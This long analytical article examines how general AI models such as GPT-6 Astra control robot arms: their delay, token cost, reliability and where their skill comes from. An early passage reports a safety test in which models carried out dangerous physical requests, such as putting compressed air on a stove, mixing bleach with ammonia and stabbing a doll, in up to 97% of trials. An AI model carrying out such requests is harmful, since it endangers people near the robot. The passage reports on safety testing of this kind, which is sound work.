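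A robot can also do harm by following instructions competently. Robocurve's RoboHarm test, released in September, measures whether models will carry out dangerous requests with a real robot arm. It compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, on five tasks with 20 trials each. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a stove, another was to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, and a third was to stab the object that wasn't bread, which was a baby doll.

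Astra completed 62% of the harmful tasks, according to 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026), an AI-written news item reporting results that Robocurve's Jay Chooi posted. Leong (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that leading models carried out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time.

A completion rate depends on both a model's willingness to carry out a harmful instruction and its skill with the arm. A model that refuses to stab the doll and one that tries but misses both lower the rate, although only the first is safe. Unless models learn to refuse, they will probably complete more of these tasks as their control of the arm improves. The instruction about the bread never mentions a doll, so the model has to look at the table to work out what it has been asked to stab. The ability to understand a scene makes general models attractive for robots and would also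 let them notice the danger, but on this evidence Astra often failed to act on it.

General models can do better than this. Gemini 4 Argon resisted nearly every attempt in Google's test of disguised harmful requests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Argon wasn't controlling an arm and the requests were different. But they suggest that refusal depends on how a company trains its model rather than on whether the model is general or specialised.

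### Which tasks work so far

Moving solid objects to places with some room for error is now reliable, at least on an uncluttered table with somebody watching. Astra did this in 19 of 20 tries for Robocurve and 17 of 18 for the Joint Research Team, and it completed 29 of 30 real tasks for Luma. That is 65 successes in 68 attempts, though the set-ups were too different for a formal average. OpenAI's claim that general models can be applied directly to robots is correct for this kind of work, although several robot models can do it too, and faster.

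Performance on tasks involving tools, cloth and rope is improving. GPT-6.2 Astra's gains on Ember-0 came within two months, with no reported change of robot. Success with the tongs was rare and is now fairly dependable, while the knot and T-shirt tasks have only just become possible.

Tight fits are harder to classify. The original Astra succeeded in only two of 31 attempts, counting puzzle pieces and plugs together. Newer models seem to be better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot benchmarks into a single rating, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading model's odds of success rose 21-fold, though this doesn't mean it succeeded 21 times as often. Seeing a newer model insert a plug would be stronger evidence, since all 11 failed plug attempts used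 the original Astra.

General models still mostly fail at long and complicated jobs. Astra completed fewer than half of its search tasks with the wheeled robot. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best general model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground.

Playground calculates that this could rise to nine in ten within a year if models keep improving as fast as they have since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would be about a quarter. The gap between those forecasts reflects how uncertain the trend is. The faster forecast assumes that jumps like the two in November will continue, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days. In Playground's rating system, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so those two models raised the odds about fivefold,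 compared with a little more than ninefold over the whole three months.

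## Whether a large remote model can be fast and cheap enough

GPT-6 Astra runs in a data centre and often needs many seconds to choose a movement. In most of the tests so far, the simulator paused while Astra computed the next movement, or an operator was willing to wait. A working robot has to react fast enough to keep up with a conveyor, tend a frying pan or keep its balance. OpenAI also charges for every token, which adds to the cost of running the robot.

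### Where the seconds go

The delay between seeing and acting has four parts:

delay = network + reading + reasoning + output

The images travel to the data centre, where the model reads them and the text, reasons about them and writes out a command. The arm starts to move only after the command travels back.

On a good connection, a message and its reply spend perhaps a tenth of a second on the network. Generating the reply can take much longer. A model can read thousands of tokens at once, but it has to write its reasoning and answer one token at a time, so long reasoning causes a long delay. Xu Huazhe of Tsinghua University said on a podcast that Astra's reasoning is very long and takes about the same time for simple tasks as for complex ones, according to 虎嗅网.

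The same article reports that Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision when in direct control, a figure it credits to Nvidia's *Astranomy*. Luma's figure for real robots is similar, at about 19 seconds per turn. If the network accounts for a tenth of a second, that is about 0.5% of the delay, so running Astra on the robot itself would barely speed it up, even if it could fit there. Network delay would matter much more for a model that could answer in 50 milliseconds.

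The delay also depends on how much the model has to write. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot's humanoid walking test required 1,625 numbers per answer, and each call took 39.86 seconds on average. Researchers also measure delay differently. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures from the arrival of the latest observation to the start of the next action, so a "decision" can include several tool calls. It then takes the median for each run, which doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take, though a robot has to cope with those too.

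### Placing, catching and balancing

An object on a table stays where it is, so even a slow model can put it away eventually. If the job takes 20 decisions at 18.56 seconds each, they add up to about 371 seconds, not counting the arm's movement. 虎嗅网 gives the cycle time for loading parts on a BMW production line as 37 seconds, so Astra would be ten times too slow. To keep up, it would have to make each decision in well under two seconds or finish the job in one or two decisions.

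Whole attempts are slow too. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra averaged 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, roughly nine times as long as starVLA, a family of VLAs. On RoboDojo it took 28.4 minutes, more than ten times as long, and attempts on real robots could last about 20 minutes. The researchers warn that the test conditions weren't directly comparable. Someone in the industry told 数智前线, in an article carried by 虎嗅网, that online videos of Astra controlling robots usually have to be sped up 16 or even 32 times to be watchable.

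A robot controlled at this speed can't catch a ball. One tossed from three metres away at five metres per second arrives in 0.6 seconds, and the robot must observe it several times to predict where it will come down.

Balancing is harder still, because the robot can never stop doing it. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is about

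θ = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds. A lean of one degree grows to about 14 degrees in one second, and the robot hits the floor within two seconds.

An X user nevertheless tried using Astra as a walking controller. Astra set the joint targets for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, at 50 hertz. 机器之心 reports that the simulator had to pause for every call and that 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. If each call had taken 18.56 seconds, the run would have taken 77 minutes.

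Galbot's humanoid test also used 250 calls, for 30 seconds of motion. Each call covered 0.12 seconds of motion on average, and Astra was about 330 times too slow for real time. The trained motion planner in the same study took about 0.08 seconds to plan.

### A kitchen that doesn't wait

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra in a simulated apartment that accounts for the model's thinking time. Astra controlled a simulated AgiBot G2 robot using only the robot's own cameras and sensors and a description of its body. The software measures the time between each observation and the next command, including any tool use and communication but excluding the time the computer needs to draw the scene. It then advances the simulation by that amount while the robot carries on with its previous command, as a real robot would.

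The simulator models heat flowing from burner to pan to food, so an egg keeps cooking while Astra reasons. In the run that ended with a charred egg, the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set. Astra took eight of those seconds to decide to turn the burner off, and presumably spent most of the rest making further decisions and moving the hand to the control.

A slow cook can compensate by turning off the burner early. Astra acted as though the food would stop cooking until its next action, as it would in most simulators. Telling the model how long its own actions take might help it overcook fewer eggs, but wouldn't make it any faster.

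Astra also left the refrigerator open while it carried fruit to a table. The Joint Research Team attributes this to Astra losing track of the rest of the home, not to delay, so a faster model would still have left the door open.

The team proposes that future tests should score results by when they arrive. In its example, breakfast earns full marks if the robot serves it within 15 minutes and nothing after 30, so eggs and toast in ten minutes would beat a full breakfast in an hour. But scores would vary with how busy the model's servers are. A simulator could instead advance its clock by a fixed amount per token, which would make scores repeatable but wouldn't measure the delay a customer would experience.

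### What an attempt costs

Jedlicki and colleagues list the prices they used for Astra. A million tokens of new input cost $10, or $12.50 if the service stores them for reuse. Reading a million stored tokens costs $1, and a million tokens of output cost $50.

The price of stored, or cached, input matters most because many harnesses send the whole conversation again on every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, an attempt with n turns uses

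total input = k × n(n + 1)/2

If each turn adds 3,000 tokens and each request includes the full history, 100 turns use about 15 million input tokens, of which 300,000, or 2%, are new. A harness that discards old images uses fewer tokens.

In Galbot's records of 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks, direct control used 1.132 billion tokens, or about 22.6 million per attempt, and 98% of those tokens were cached input. When the robot model π0.5 proposed the movements, usage fell to 12.5 million tokens per attempt.

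The Joint Research Team also found that about 98% of its tokens were cached input, and it estimates costs at $1 per million tokens. At that rate, Galbot's attempts cost about $23 each with direct control and $12.50 with the policy's help. But the uncached 2% is expensive, and at the prices Jedlicki's team used, the attempts cost about $29 and $17. If caching doesn't work, a direct-control attempt would cost about $228.

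Direct control succeeded 13 times and the pair 24 times. Including the cost of failed attempts, each success cost about $111 with direct control and $35 with the pair. But pairing doesn't always reduce the number of requests to Astra. On RoboCasa365, the pair made a median of 108 requests per attempt, compared with 85 for direct control, because Astra still had to review what the policy proposed.

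| Test | Astra's role | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, memory tasks | Direct control | $0.39 |
| LIBERO-Long++ | Direct control with notes | about $1 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Direct control with notes | about $9 |
| RoboDojo, Galbot's ten tasks | Reviewing π0.5 | about $17 |
| Nvidia's test | Reviewing a VLA | $17.72 |
| RoboDojo, Galbot's ten tasks | Direct control | about $29 |
| Putting a pen in a holder | Direct control | $55 |

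The two LIBERO figures use the $1 rule, and the Galbot figures use the listed prices. In the extreme case of the pen, which 虎嗅网 attributes to the Joint Research Team, the outlet says Astra took more than four hours over a job that takes a person a few seconds. Slow attempts don't always cost much, though. On LIBERO-Long++, an attempt takes nearly an hour of reasoning and tool use but costs only about a dollar. Retrying takes a lot of both time and money, and with the extended step budget a RoboDojo attempt took more than three hours on average.

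RoboMME is cheap because Astra needed an average of only 9.5 calls per attempt, at about 4 cents per call. At that price, the 20 decisions in the BMW example would cost about 80 cents. At $30 an hour, a worker costs the company about 31 cents per 37-second cycle. On these favourable assumptions, and ignoring the price of the robot, Astra would cost less than three times as much as the worker but take ten times as long. Speed may be the bigger obstacle for short, repetitive jobs.

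### When the connection fails

A robot that loses its connection to a remote model has to keep working or at least stop safely, even if it is carrying a pan of hot oil. It also has no way to know how long it will wait for the model's next decision. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. That may be acceptable for a robot that tidies a living room, but in a factory, every robot that depends on the same service would stop at the same time.

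Keeping the most urgent functions on the robot would solve part of the problem. The controller that kept the real Unitree G1 stable while Astra reasoned could presumably do the same during an outage. The robot would also need local software that can finish the current step or abandon it safely, because an action such as putting down a pan takes more skill than standing still.

A robot that has to complete whole jobs offline needs a capable model on board. Dedicated robot models already run fast enough on board. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* describes how to run one of Nvidia's VLAs on a computer built for robots. Storing many of the model's numbers in four bits each helped cut the time per run from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds, or about 25 runs per second, with no measurable loss in task success. Such a model can finish a grasp without the network, but it may fail to choose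 a suitable next action if the shelf is full.

Carmakers have the same problem, since a self-driving car can't wait for a data centre before it brakes. In NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), Marco Pavone and Boris Ivanovic describe larger models as a foundation for developing reasoning models that fit a vehicle's computer and respond in time. Robot makers could do the same, although a household robot has to handle a wide range of objects, whereas a car mostly has to avoid contact with them.

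### Faster models, fewer calls

A model could save a lot of time by reasoning less about easy movements. If Xu is right that Astra reasons for about as long on simple tasks as on hard ones, much of that reasoning is wasted when the arm is crossing empty space. Smaller models also help, but Luma's ZAP takes about six seconds per turn, so it would still need about two minutes for 20 decisions.

Longer actions have brought some of the clearest measured savings. Because the harness resends the conversation each turn, halving the number of turns cuts total input to about a quarter. When the Joint Research Team let Astra choose between one and four movements at a time, the cost per success fell from about $16 to $6 by the $1 rule, if the team's token counts are averages per attempt, as they appear to be. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (October 2026) reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer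 tokens for robot agents that use Astra. However, the robot goes longer without a correction, so longer actions are safest when nothing else in the scene is moving.

Programs written in advance reduce delay and cost further, since the model does its reasoning before the robot starts work. ASPIRE's practice and debugging cost about $12.90 per simulated task. A line with a 37-second cycle completes about 780 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so the same expense spread over one shift would be less than 2 cents per cycle.

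The difficulty arises when something unexpected makes the program fail. If this happens in 2% of cycles and Astra needs 371 seconds to sort out each failure, that adds an average of 7.4 seconds per cycle and slows the line by a fifth. A factory could avoid this delay by having the robot set the awkward part aside, but someone would then have to be there to handle it.

General models can also help produce a fast controller. Zhu Wentao, an assistant professor at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, said a student gave Astra a single instruction and left it running in a simulator for a day and a half, during which it trained a policy that made a robot hand spin a pen (虎嗅网). Moving an object within the hand is among the things Astra does worst when it chooses each movement itself. The policy worked in simulation, which is only the first step towards using it on a real hand.

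Distillation would train a small local model to make the large model's decisions, using recordings of what the large one does. Fang's team did something close to this when it trained π0.5 further on its system's own successes, which cut calls to the general model by about 40%. The other 60% still depended on a large model. The small model also learns mainly from the situations in its recordings, so the robot may lose its best source of help in unfamiliar situations.

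Robot companies that have tested Astra on their own machines still complain about its speed and token use, according to 第一财经's *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (30 November 2026). Several are building harnesses around it while continuing to improve their own models. Gan Ruyi, who leads algorithm development at the robotics company 自变量, said a harness determines, among other things, which skill to use and whether to continue.

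## Whether the skill comes from general training, and what robot data still adds

OpenAI's bet assumes that robot skill comes with general ability, but many general models are very poor at controlling robots. Zhang and colleagues connected three general models, all at medium reasoning effort, to the simulated arms of the RoboDojo benchmark through the same harness. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 22.48%, compared with 1.92% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash and 0.88% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-Flash had ten attempts per task instead of 50, but that can't explain so wide a gap.

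So being a large general model isn't enough. The strength of OpenAI's case depends on what changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra. If better general training caused the improvement, the next model should improve again without any robot data. If OpenAI trained Astra on robot recordings, its success partly supports the approach of companies that have been collecting such recordings.

### Robot control across successive models

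In July 2026, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic published the best record of how general models performed at robot control before Astra. The models directly controlled a simulated arm and attempted 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on a stove. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts. But newer models got further before they failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. The researchers describe these as chat models with no robotics training, though Anthropic can vouch only for its own.

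Anthropic also tested its models on a robot dog. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks the teams had completed. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, attributes the improvement simply to scaling up a general model.

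That goes further than the evidence. Opus 4.1 and 4.7 may differ in training data and methods as well as scale. A commercial robot dog also comes with software that makes it walk, so much of the work was programming, which general models were already good at. Opus 4.7 failed only one task, repositioning a ball, which required the robot to handle an object. Ilie and colleagues write that language models are far from having solved robotics.

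*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, October 2026) compared six newer models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. Each model chose hand positions from two camera images and the robot's own measurements, with no demonstrations. The table shows success rates over 100 attempts at each level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
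| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 38% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did as well as Astra, so whatever produces the skill isn't unique to OpenAI. The models also shared some weaknesses. They often put two groceries in a basket, but none put two mugs on the correct plates in 180 attempts.

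The apparently enormous improvement since July is hard to judge because the two studies used different harnesses and have no model in common. Rankings can also change with the harness. In an internal Anthropic test on RoboDojo, Opus 5.5 scored 39.4% and Astra 29.8%, the reverse of their order here. In the same test, reported on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, scores rose from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

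Playground finds a similar acceleration across many benchmarks. The leading system's odds rose 2.4-fold over a year, then ninefold over the next three months. General models now hold the top two places in Playground's index.

### What might explain the jump

Part of the jump may be arithmetic, because the chances of failure add up over a long task. If a task needs ten movements to go right and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of completing it is

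S = q¹⁰

A model that gets 62% of movements right completes fewer than 1% of tasks. At 86% it completes about 22%, and at 96% about 66%. Steady improvement in single movements would therefore look like a sudden breakthrough in task completion. This fits the July results, in which models got better at reaching and grasping but hardly ever finished a task.

That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5 so well. GPT-5.5 got a partial-credit score of only 1.13 out of 100 on RoboDojo, compared with 28.97 for Astra. A model that got most of its movements right should have scored higher. GPT-5.5 seems to have failed near the start of almost every attempt, so Astra probably gained some ability that GPT-5.5 largely lacked.

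One candidate is the ability to locate things in space. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between GPT-5.5 and Astra. The score rose from 76.9% to 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a described item in a screenshot, and from 83.3% to 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. To place a gripper, a model must turn a picture into coordinates, as it does when clicking a small button, and reason about three dimensions, as it does when designing a machine part.

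Berman's team found direct evidence that difficulty locating objects was holding models back. The team gave models a small red cross that they could move around the image from the gripper's camera. At each point, the software reported which object was there and how far away it was. On ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%, with no change to the model. Older Claude models did better with another model's description of the scene than with the images themselves. The newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with descriptions, so they were getting useful spatial information from the images.

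If spatial skill learned on computers were the whole explanation, scores on computer tasks should predict scores on robots. Anthropic's table allows a rough check.

| Model | RoboDojo | Computer use (OSWorld 2.1, partial credit) | Chart reading (Chartography) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% | 89.3% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.4% | 87.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
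| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% | 83.5% | 44.8% |

Among the Claude models, all three scores rise together. But Astra was the worst at using a computer and still did slightly better than Fable 5.1 on RoboDojo. That lead was small even though Astra was far better at reading charts. Four models are too few to rule much out, but neither computer test is a good substitute for testing a model on a robot.

Longer reasoning explains some of the improvement. In the tests by Espinola and colleagues, Astra's success rate rose from 28% at low effort to 44% at high effort. It made about the same number of calls at every level, so the gain came from more reasoning per movement. But in July, Berman's team had found that extra reasoning made little difference to most results. Opus 5 didn't benefit either, though its drop from 12% to 6% could be chance. Opus 5.5 did no better than Opus 5 at low effort, but at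 high effort it succeeded more than five times as often. Newer models apparently make better use of extra reasoning about movement, but these results don't show how they learned to.

Newer models may also be better at learning from the effects of their own actions. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, Berman's team found that most newer Claude models started about as badly as older ones but improved more on later tries. This ability also helped on the LIBERO-10 test, where the arm covered on average only about two thirds of the distance a model commanded, so the model had to detect the shortfall and correct it. In ARC-AGI-3, a test of the same general kind, a model has to work out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 99.9%, although OpenAI changed two harness settings for Astra.

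Scale is the hardest explanation to test, because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's size. Prices are weak evidence that size isn't the only factor. Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.2 is more than twice as successful on RoboDojo. These explanations could all be partly true. To separate them, a developer would have to train versions of one model that differ in only one respect.

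### What OpenAI has disclosed

In its launch post, OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't mention robots. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data only as "diverse datasets", which OpenAI filtered partly to reduce personal information. The vision section covers whether Astra responds safely to harmful requests that include images, not how well it judges distance.

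These descriptions do not show whether the model was trained on no robot recordings or on thousands of hours of them. They also do not rule out practice in simulators, which would give a model experience of moving things without any data from real robots. OpenAI could have used its own recordings, since it began building a laboratory to collect them 19 months before Astra's release.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Astra doesn't owe most of its skill to such recordings. Anthropic's models were improving at robot control before July, and Anthropic says they had received no robotics training. Astra is also weakest at precise contact, which recordings of skilled people ought to teach. Its skill also extends beyond the Franka arms used in OpenAI's laboratory and in LIBERO, since it did well on RoboDojo, which simulates a different make.

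None of this rules out a smaller contribution from robot data. A modest number of recordings might teach a model how grippers approach objects without making it precise enough to insert a plug. Gemini 4 Argon's equal score does little to rule this out, because Google has plenty of robot data it could have used. General training probably accounts for most of Astra's skill, but only OpenAI can confirm it.

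### One demonstration or a prepared package

Robot data can also help a general model at run time, but the results so far seem contradictory. Demonstrations made Astra worse in one study and much better in another.

Zhang's team gave Astra one demonstration of each task, recorded with the objects in different positions from those in the test. In 340 attempts across 34 RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded 22.9% of the time without a demonstration. The rate fell to 17.9% when Astra received images and hand positions from the demonstration, and to 12.9% when it received a text description instead. The drop from 22.9% to 17.9% could be due to chance, but the drop to 12.9% is too large for chance to explain.

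The demonstrations hardly ever taught Astra a task it couldn't already do. On the 15 tasks where it had failed every time without help, it succeeded twice in 150 attempts with images and never with text. On the other 19 tasks, successes fell from 78 to 59 with images and to 44 with text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Astra may have already understood the tasks and failed because its movements were imprecise, in which case an example would add little. It may also have copied positions that were right only in the example. If the demonstration shows a gripper closing on a cup at x = 0.30 and the cup is now at x = 0.22, a model that reuses the number will miss by 8 centimetres.

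*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* used demonstrations very differently. Before the test, Astra prepared what the Joint Research Team calls a knowledge package for each task, deciding for itself what to keep. The packages usually contained written advice, recorded movements and grasps, reference images, and ways to check whether a step had worked. They also contained Python programs that could find a suitable recorded movement and adapt it to the current scene. The team then froze the package, so Astra began every test attempt with the same copy.

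On four tasks from SIMPLE, a simulated benchmark for humanoids, the packages raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% and shortened its successful attempts. Notes prepared from demonstrations also helped in the team's own RoboDojo experiment, roughly doubling Astra's success rate, so the choice of benchmark doesn't explain the difference from Zhang's result.

The programs probably matter a great deal, but this is an inference because the team didn't test the parts of a package separately. With a single example, Astra has to work out during the attempt which parts of it apply, whereas with a package it has done most of that work beforehand, often from several examples, and code can recalculate the positions. In a task that involved loading a ball into a box with two hands, the work surface was 4 to 5 centimetres higher or lower than in the recording. Astra adjusted the recorded movement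 to the new height and kept the way the two hands supported the ball.

The benefit shrinks as the test moves away from the recorded tasks. A stored grasp for a mug is useful for the same mug in another place, less useful for a jug and useless for a tap. On a task with no close match, Astra has only the package's general advice and its earlier training. Robot models also have difficulty with unfamiliar tasks, often more than Astra does, as most of them showed on RoboDojo's Open tasks.

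Somebody also has to record the demonstrations for a package. This adds little expense when a benchmark already includes them, but the Joint Research Team found recording them on real robots expensive. A model can avoid this by learning from its own practice, as in the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, but practice on a real robot has other drawbacks, such as broken equipment.

### What training on robot data still adds

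Training a model on a few demonstrations can help it more than seeing one example at run time helped Astra. Nvidia's robot model GR00T 2 needed five demonstrations of each task to reach its 95% average. According to 凤凰网, the demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data per task, and the training took about half an hour on one graphics card, though the model had already learned from a huge collection of videos of human hands.

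This result isn't directly comparable with Astra's on SIMPLE, because the tasks, robots and starting points differ. Training also puts the skill in the weights of a fairly small model, which can then use it immediately. Astra has to consult its package in every attempt, and even with the package, it doesn't make decisions fast enough to handle moving objects.

Robot experience seems to help most with the last few millimetres of a movement. Nvidia also used reinforcement learning on real robots for precise jobs, and 凤凰网 reports success rates of 94% for plugging in a cable and 96% for a charger. The original Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert plugs with real robots. Nvidia trained specifically for its tasks and ran the tests itself, while Astra had no such practice, so the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of model is better. Nvidia's results show that current robots can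 insert plugs, and that practice on a physical robot is one way to learn how.

OpenAI could train a general model on the experience from such practice instead of building a separate robot model, and it already has somewhere to collect that experience.

### OpenAI's data laboratory

OpenAI began building its robot-data laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. By January 2026 the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size, according to a *Business Insider* investigation summarised by 凤凰网. Its roughly 100 workers steer Franka robot arms with 3D-printed controllers while cameras record the scene. The laboratory also had a humanoid-like machine, but most of the data came from the arms.

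OpenAI has not announced a decision on the laboratory's future, but in September it was hiring for data collection as well as electronics and motors, and it kept advertising robotics jobs after the reorganisation.

As a rough estimate, if 100 people at the laboratory each recorded four usable hours a day for 250 days, they would produce 100,000 hours a year, a fifth of what Generalist used for GEN-1. Counted as before, at 50 movements per second and one token per movement, a year's recordings without the images would be less than a thousandth of the data that the largest AI models train on. OpenAI could therefore add all of its robot data to a core model without making it less general in its other work. It is uncertain whether such a small share would improve the model's control of a robot, although developers can repeat valuable data or save it for a late stage of training.

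OpenAI could also use the recordings to train a fast controller, or keep the laboratory mainly for testing. 凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI could use the laboratory's equipment to test how well the general models work on real robots. These tests would be useful even if OpenAI never trained on another recording, since many of Astra's problems with contact and delay have not shown up in simulators.

But Fradin's stated aim, to make the next core models better at robotics, suggests that OpenAI will train them on at least some of the data. If so, OpenAI is betting that one shared model can learn both to write software and to move a robot's hand, and that each kind of training will help the other. That bet is more cautious and more plausible than doing without robot data. If a future GPT model learned to insert plugs after training on the laboratory's recordings, OpenAI would have good evidence against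 maintaining a separate robot model, but Generalist could still be right that physical skill has to come from physical data.
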